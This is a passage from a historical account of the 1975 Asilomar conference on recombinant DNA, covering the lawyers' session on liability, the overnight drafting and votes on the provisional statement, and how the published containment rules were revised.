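The programme had asked Dworkin to cover the legal liability of researchers and their institutions, along with workplace safety law, informed consent and insurance. He thought that a legal audience would have found what he said elementary. It depended on four ideas:

- Negligence: causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position.
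- Strict liability: responsibility for harm even when one has been careful. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.
- Proximate cause: a connection between someone's conduct and an injury that is close enough for the law to hold that person responsible. A foreseeable injury usually qualifies, and a freak accident often doesn't.
- Workers' compensation: a system of insurance under state law that pays employees who are hurt at work, whoever was at fault. In return, they usually give up the right to sue their employer.

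He also told the scientists that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave employers a general duty to keep the workplace free from hazards, and he pointed out that the statute does not say "reasonably free". This made the duty sound stricter than it is, because it covers only *recognized* hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. In 1975 people could have argued about whether gene splicing was a recognized hazard, but the July 1974 letter would have made it harder for a university to say it had not known of the risk.

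An invented case shows how these rules fit together. Suppose a technician at a private university swallows some *E. coli* while pipetting by mouth. The bacteria carry a plasmid for resistance to two antibiotics, and the plasmid passes to another strain in her gut. She develops an infection that the usual drugs don't cure, and her husband catches it.

The technician would claim workers' compensation. She would have to show that she caught the infection through her work, but not that anyone had been careless. She would get her medical costs and part of her lost wages, and she generally could not sue the university. According to Time, the lawyers warned that a technician might sue the head of the laboratory. Whether she could would depend on the state, because many states protected fellow employees as well as employers from such suits.

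Her husband is not an employee, so he could sue both the head of the laboratory and the university, which is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. He would have to prove that the laboratory had not taken reasonable care, that this had made him ill, and that such an illness was foreseeable. If scientists had by then agreed on rules against pipetting by mouth, a jury could treat breaking them as evidence of carelessness. The plasmid might also help his case, since a deliberately assembled combination of genes would be easier to trace than an ordinary infection. If he had instead developed cancer twenty years later, its source would be much harder to prove.

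He might also argue that recombinant DNA work was dangerous enough to justify strict liability. If the court agreed, he would not have to prove carelessness, but he would still have to show that the work had caused his illness. The technique was about two years old, and no court had ruled on the question.

The Department of Labor could act separately against the university, even if no one had fallen ill. It would have to show that the university had left in place a recognized and serious hazard that it could have removed. The fines were modest at the time, at most $1,000 for a serious violation and $10,000 for a wilful or repeated one.

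Most of the financial danger therefore came from lawsuits by people outside the laboratory. Dworkin told the scientists that they and their universities could "both get nailed", and mentioned a multi-million-dollar lawsuit. He added that judges are experts only in law, and that juries are used precisely because jurors "are experts in nothing". Michael Rogers of *Rolling Stone* thought this was the perfect thing to say to people who cared so much about expertise.

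The Department of Labor seems to have alarmed the audience as much as the lawsuits did. Dworkin suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might have the final say over rules for recombinant DNA, and people kept returning to this in the discussion. The journalist John Lear, quoted by Grace, wrote that the scientists could not calmly contemplate inspectors arriving unannounced to hand out fines or jail sentences. They were used to the NIH, whose rules researchers largely wrote themselves. Richard Roblin of the organizing committee recalled that few of them had known the Department of Labor was responsible for safety in their laboratories.

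Dworkin says that many listeners thought he opposed the research and was enjoying himself. He had meant to help by advising them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to keep outsiders away. Robert Sinsheimer, a Caltech biologist and one of the more cautious participants, was disturbed because he thought his colleagues were reacting to the danger of being sued and not to the moral problem. He said that if an experiment gave someone cancer, the point was not that the scientist would have to pay them a million dollars.

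### Did fear of lawsuits produce the agreement?

Many accounts credit this evening with making agreement possible. Time wrote that the lawyers' "calculated shock treatment worked", and Capron's story about the Singers suggests that it was at least partly calculated. Rogers remembers the room going very quiet as the lawyers broke the scientists' isolation from the outside world. Fredrickson writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks", and that the organizing committee now realized its statement had to be definitive. Berg went furthest, in interviews from 2011 and 2015 that Grace quotes, calling the evening the turning point of the meeting and saying that people who had simply wanted to get on with their work now felt they could not leave without making a recommendation.

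Most of this testimony is late or second-hand. Rogers spoke about fifty years after the conference, and Berg at least thirty-six. Fredrickson is not on the participant list and worked from the tapes, documents and interviews. Matthew Cobb told the Science History Institute that the lawyers badly frightened the scientists, but he attributed this to people who were there and said only that the talk of lawsuits "allegedly" sent a chill through the room.

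Dworkin's evidence is better because it is closer to the event. On Thursday, several of the people who had drafted the conference statement told him that the legal discussion had had a major impact on their thinking and on the text. They may have been saying this out of politeness, and he published it three years later. In the same article, he complains that the organizers scheduled the policy experts too late to have much impact. He had the impression that a select group had also been drafting on the earlier nights, without asking for the lawyers' input.

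The committee had probably intended to produce a conference statement since September 1974, when it drew up most of the programme. Baltimore announced the plan on Monday morning, and the printed programme set aside Thursday for "discussion and adoption of conference statement", so the idea certainly did not come from the lawyers.

Most of the substance also predated Wednesday evening. All three working groups had already proposed containment rules, and the virus group had tightened its position after Tuesday's arguments. The *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings*, drafted that night, does not mention lawsuits or liability. It calls for laboratories to train their staff, tell them about the hazards and monitor their health, including through regular blood tests. A lawyer would approve of these measures, but Novick's group had already made training its main recommendation on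 containment. The health checks could have come from Dworkin's talk, although any of the safety officers present might have suggested them.

In their report, Berg and colleagues credit the workshops on safer vectors and hosts, not the lawyers. This is weak evidence against the lawyers' influence, since the organizers had little reason to tell the Academy that fear of being sued had moved their colleagues. Stronger evidence is that well over a third of the non-journalist participants worked outside the United States. The lawyers spoke about American law, and biologists working abroad had little to fear from the US Department of Labor.

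The session probably did more to make the Americans willing to accept some set of rules than to decide what those rules were. Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, says it made some scientists readier to proceed cautiously and accept a little regulation, which they wanted to come from the NIH, which funded them, and not from an unfamiliar part of the government. Berg recalled the lawyers telling James Watson that people could close down his laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor if anything went wrong, but Watson still voted against the statement the next day.

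## The provisional statement, the final debate and the votes

After the lawyers' session on Wednesday, the five members of the organizing committee stayed up to write the text that the participants would vote on. Everyone had a copy of the five-page text for the last session, which opened at 8:30 the next morning, so hardly anyone outside the committee can have had much time to read it.

### The overnight draft

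The working groups had used different scales of hazard, and the committee needed a single scale. In the *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings* it settled on three levels of containment, adapted from the National Cancer Institute standards that the virus group had favoured. Low containment meant good practice in a medical laboratory. Moderate containment added gloves, safety cabinets and rooms with restricted access. High containment meant an isolated facility with air locks and showers.

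The text had six sections. After an introduction and general principles, the committee matched types of experiment to the three levels. It then covered practical steps, such as training, and a model procedure for checking laboratories. The last section listed six questions that nobody could yet answer, including whether bacteria would use animal genes and whether hybrid virus DNA could cause tumours in animals.

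For moderate and high containment, the committee allowed only vectors designed for greater safety, which it acknowledged were still in development. Experiments at those levels would therefore have to wait, with a few exceptions for purified pieces of viral DNA.

In another respect the draft was looser than the proposal Richard Novick's plasmid group had presented on Tuesday, which included a class of experiments that nobody should do for now. The committee left out that class and allowed work even on bacteria that were likely to make a poison, under high containment. The only thing it asked people to put off, in a passage about bacterial genes, was large-scale use in industry, commerce or farming.

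### Thursday morning

The session was scheduled to end at noon. Paul Berg chaired it and, according to Fredrickson, was keenly aware of the deadline. Berg began by reminding the participants that the committee had undertaken to bring experts together, find out what they agreed on and put it in a statement, and report to the National Academy of Sciences. Then he opened discussion of the first section.

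Several people immediately asked how to get changes into the wording and whether their chance to do so would end with the session. A committee member assured them that the text had not been "written in a vacuum" and reflected what people seemed to have agreed so far. Someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, and Berg said he preferred a more informal way of reaching consensus. His preference was understandable, with well over a hundred people and three and a half hours to cover five pages, but it left everyone unsure what would count as approval.

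Sydney Brenner, one of the drafters, then forced a vote by suggesting that Berg test the reaction to one statement: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The first part comes almost word for word from the committee's draft, but the draft had said only that the pause "ought not to be left unresolved". Hands went up, and Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. People were visibly relieved. From then on, they argued about the conditions for going back to work rather than whether to go back.

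Participants suggested grammatical changes to the second section until someone persuaded them to concentrate on substance. They then let Berg declare general agreement that some experiments should proceed, with reservations, and that some should not. The agreement that some should not proceed restored something like the ban the committee had dropped overnight.

The discussion deteriorated when it reached the containment levels. People disagreed strongly over details and repeatedly tried to amend the definitions of hazard from the floor. Berg listened patiently and took a show of hands whenever he thought it would help. One man shouted that his working group's carefully prepared statement had "been prostituted". Fredrickson does not name him, but members of two groups had reason to complain, because the committee had reduced Novick's six classes to three levels and lowered the ratings that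 Donald Brown's group had given to shotgun experiments.

When the first lunch bell rang, nobody had discussed section 5, the procedure for checking laboratories. Berg raised his voice over the noise and asked everyone in favour of "this as a provisional statement" to raise a hand. Stanley Cohen protested loudly that he could not support something without seeing its wording. People had been amending the text all morning and had no clean copy. Berg then asked who was opposed, and the statement passed.

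The five Soviet scientists had been asked to stay to the end. Their spokesman, the chemist A. A. Bayev, said they agreed with the consensus and that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The conference ended at 12:15.

### Who voted against it

Fredrickson quotes "Roberts" as counting "somewhere about four hands" against. He probably meant Michael Rogers, whose book he cites in his note on the vote, although Richard Roberts of Cold Spring Harbor was at the conference.

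Fredrickson names five opponents: Joshua Lederberg, James Watson, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski of the University of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute. His sources for the first three seem to be the books by Rogers and John Lear. Szybalski and Kourilsky told him about their own votes about fifteen years later. Szybalski recalled that he was strongly opposed and "vocally objected". Kourilsky remembered four or five votes against, which fits the five names.

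Nobody seems to have counted the votes in favour or asked for abstentions. Five people would be just under 4 per cent of the 134 participants who were not journalists.

As far as anyone knows, none of the five wanted stricter rules. Watson and Lederberg had both objected to the plasmid group's report on Tuesday. Cohen said he objected to the procedure, although he also had his own research and a patent application to think about. Szybalski and Kourilsky both worked on phage lambda, but their reasons are less clear. The people who had argued for more caution, such as Andrew Lewis, Roy Curtiss and Robert Sinsheimer, are not among the known opponents. This suggests that the committee's statement was acceptable to cautious people and lost votes mainly among those who found it too restrictive or too rushed. Watson and Cohen had both signed the July 1974 letter.

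Ephraim Anderson, who had harshly criticized the conference, voted yes. He told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so "couldn't be completely negative". His vote was closer to an abstention, and probably not the only one like that. Cohen had a similar complaint but voted no.

### Rules by the next day

On Friday 28 February, the day after the vote, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, so it now applied to much of American biology. Anderson had voted for the statement thinking he was leaving the matter open.

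This makes Cohen's objection look stronger. Fredrickson does not explain what the NIH committee did about Thursday's amendments, or whether it included section 5, which the participants had never debated. But the participants had just declared the pause over, and without interim rules each laboratory would have had to choose its own safeguards.

### Redrafting by post

The participants had agreed that the organizing committee would rewrite the statement to reflect the discussion, the votes and any written comments they sent in afterwards. The five members did much of this by post. On 9 April, Berg sent the other four a new version with a memo, *What Else!* (Berg, 1975), explaining who had written what. He had revised the first two sections and reworked a text by David Baltimore and Richard Roblin on containment levels and experiments, which he called "the meat of the statement". Brenner's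 sections had gone astray in the mail. Berg hoped to have everyone's comments by 20 April and to send the result to the Academy about six days later.

Librarians date the next draft to 15 April (Asilomar Conference, 1975). The surviving copy, in Maxine Singer's papers, has handwritten comments. Some are probably hers, since she wrote two pages to the other members about the latest draft on 17 April (Singer, 1975, *Memorandum from Maxine Singer to Paul Berg*).

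The committee left section 5 out of the new statement. That section had proposed that each university set up a committee to grade its laboratories as low, moderate or high. A scientist applying for a grant would attach a certificate of the laboratory's grade, and the reviewers would check that it matched the hazard before they considered the science, referring doubtful cases to the NIH's advisory committee if they wished. The drafters admitted that this would not guarantee compliance, but thought it would work well enough if investigators had "reasonable good will".

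Berg and colleagues give two reasons for dropping section 5: the participants had not discussed it, and it mainly suited American institutions. They instead attached an outline of a similar procedure to their report. These are decent reasons, but dropping the section left the published statement with no procedure for checking whether anyone followed it. Berg and colleagues also write in the report that the participants debated each section of the provisional statement, which can't be fully accurate if they did not discuss section 5.

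Some of the other changes were matters of tone. The committee had advised "the utmost caution" in February and kept this phrase in its draft of 15 April, but changed it to "considerable caution" in a later draft.

Brenner's section on what biologists still needed to find out changed more. Most of the six questions in the February text were about whether foreign DNA would work in bacteria, infect animals or cause tumours. By mid-April the section began with whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether foreign DNA affects their survival. The committee added that molecular biologists do not generally do this kind of research and would need help from people who study infection and ecology. Critics such as Anderson made much the same point about the guest list.

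Someone also seems to have asked, in the margin of the April draft, for the safety briefing to cover technicians who might not be listed as authors. The committee's final wording was that "each individual participating in the experiment" should understand the risk.

Berg submitted the report to the Academy with a letter dated 29 April. Members of the executive committee of the Academy's Assembly of Life Sciences reviewed it and approved it on 20 May. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, remarked that it was written "only to the cognoscenti in the field". *Science* published the statement on 6 June, and the Academy's *Proceedings* carried it the same month.

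### What the published statement allowed

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) starts from the principles that scientists should make containment an essential part of experimental design and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The committee admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". It described its ratings as interim and expected to revise them up or down. It also told scientists to test weakened hosts and vectors rigorously before relying on them.

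There were now four levels of containment:

- Minimal risk: the rules of a clinical laboratory. Mechanical pipettes were preferable, but cotton-plugged ones would do.
- Low risk: no pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, and cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air. Researchers could use existing vectors until safer ones became available.
- Moderate risk: gloves, cabinets for all transfers, filters on vacuum lines, and air pressure below that of the surroundings so that air leaks in and not out. Hosts and vectors had to be much less able to multiply outside the laboratory.
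- High risk: air locks, showers, changes of clothing and treatment of air and waste, with rigorously tested hosts and vectors whose growth researchers could confine to the laboratory.

The committee had added the new level at the bottom of the scale. In February even low containment had required mechanical pipettes, so the change relaxed the requirements for work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. Work with bacteria that do not normally exchange genes needed at least low-risk containment. If the experiment might make the bacteria more dangerous, or give them new abilities that could affect the environment, the level rose to moderate or high.

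Researchers could now resume, under conditions, much of the work they had been asked to stop in the July 1974 letter. They could put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria in a moderate-risk laboratory if the host and vector had a demonstrably limited ability to grow outside it. They could also extend the antibiotic resistance of bacteria that cause human disease, but only in moderate- or high-risk containment.

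The committee still wanted scientists to defer three kinds of experiment:

- cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, which it defined as Classes III, IV and V on a US government list of disease agents;
- cloning DNA that contains genes for toxins;
- growing more than 10 litres of bacteria with recombinant DNA that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

These limits became more precise during drafting. In the version of 15 April, the committee referred only to "highly pathogenic organisms" and "very large scale experiments". The later draft included the 10-litre limit but mentioned only Class III, which, taken literally, left out Classes IV and V. The committee corrected this before publication. It had meanwhile dropped the February request to postpone large-scale industrial and commercial applications in general, although it still warned that they might cause serious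 problems. The list therefore did not cover a company growing bacteria that made only harmless products.

### A shotgun experiment with mouse DNA

The July 1974 letter had asked biologists only to think carefully before doing experiments such as cutting up all the DNA of a mouse, joining the fragments to the plasmid that Cohen and Boyer used in 1973, and cloning them in *E. coli* K-12.

On Wednesday afternoon, Brown's group proposed a rating that would have required the biologist to use a high-containment laboratory. By Thursday morning the committee, whose only member from Brown's group was Brenner, had moved DNA from warm-blooded animals down to moderate risk. The biologist could now work without air locks and showers, but could no longer use the Cohen-Boyer plasmid, because moderate containment required a vector designed for safety.

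The draft of 15 April was more ambiguous. The committee still wanted weakened hosts and vectors at the moderate level, but for this experiment it asked only for "the safest vector-host system available". The biologist could have argued that an existing plasmid was the safest one available. Someone seems to have objected in the margin that this would let people start at once, citing primate DNA as an example. In the later draft, the committee added a mention of primates and required "demonstrably safe" hosts and vectors.

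The published statement replaced "safe" with "demonstrably restricted growth capabilities outside the laboratory". This is a better rule because people can measure whether a bacterium grows, rather than argue indefinitely about whether it is safe. The committee said it was concerned about warm-blooded animals because their DNA is more likely to contain hidden viruses that could cause disease in humans. The rules for a DNA fragment became looser once the biologist had fully characterized it. The biologist could then use existing vectors in a moderate-risk laboratory or safer vectors in a low-risk one.

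This biologist was therefore worse off in June 1975 than in the summer of 1974, and had to wait for someone to build and test a weakened host and vector. The pause was over for most experiments, but the conference had in effect started a new pause for this one. People working on fruit flies did much better. Brown's group had also put fruit fly shotgun experiments in the highest class, but the committee let them proceed in low-risk laboratories with the safest host and vector available.

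### How much had they agreed to?

In their report to the Academy, Berg and colleagues describe acceptance of the conference's recommendations as "nearly unanimous". Elsewhere they are more careful, saying that an overwhelming majority supported resuming most of the research under safe conditions and that virtually everyone accepted containment as an essential part of each experiment. They also acknowledge that people disagreed about how to assess the risks and what to do about them.

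Sheldon Krimsky's criticisms of the conference, as Fredrickson summarizes them, include an unclear decision-making process and the control of dissent. The first criticism seems right. Berg tried to avoid votes, then held them when he thought they would be useful, and on at least one point simply declared general agreement. Nobody had said how large a majority a proposal needed.

The second criticism is only partly fair to Thursday's session, where people interrupted, proposed amendments and complained about the text in strong language. It applies better to what came afterwards. On Tuesday, Lewis had been able to attach a page of dissent to the virus group's report, but the published statement includes no minority view and does not mention that anyone voted against it.

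The organizers' defence is that the participants had voted on the principles and could send in comments on the rest. This is convincing for the principles, because hardly anyone disputed that most of the research should resume with containment, and even some of the five opponents may have agreed. Specific ratings were also bound to change as biologists learned more, so spending another day voting on them would have made little sense.

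But the ratings decided who could go back to work, and the defence is weaker for them. Participants could influence the committee by writing in, but they could not vote on the result. The organizers recommended sending them the new statement after the Academy had approved it, when it was too late to object. The committee does not seem to have used this freedom to weaken what people had voted for. On mouse DNA, its last changes closed a loophole that it had opened in its April draft. To check that the committee had not weakened the statement, a participant would have had to compare the published text with Thursday's debate, but the verbatim record was on tapes that the organizers had asked the Academy not to copy.
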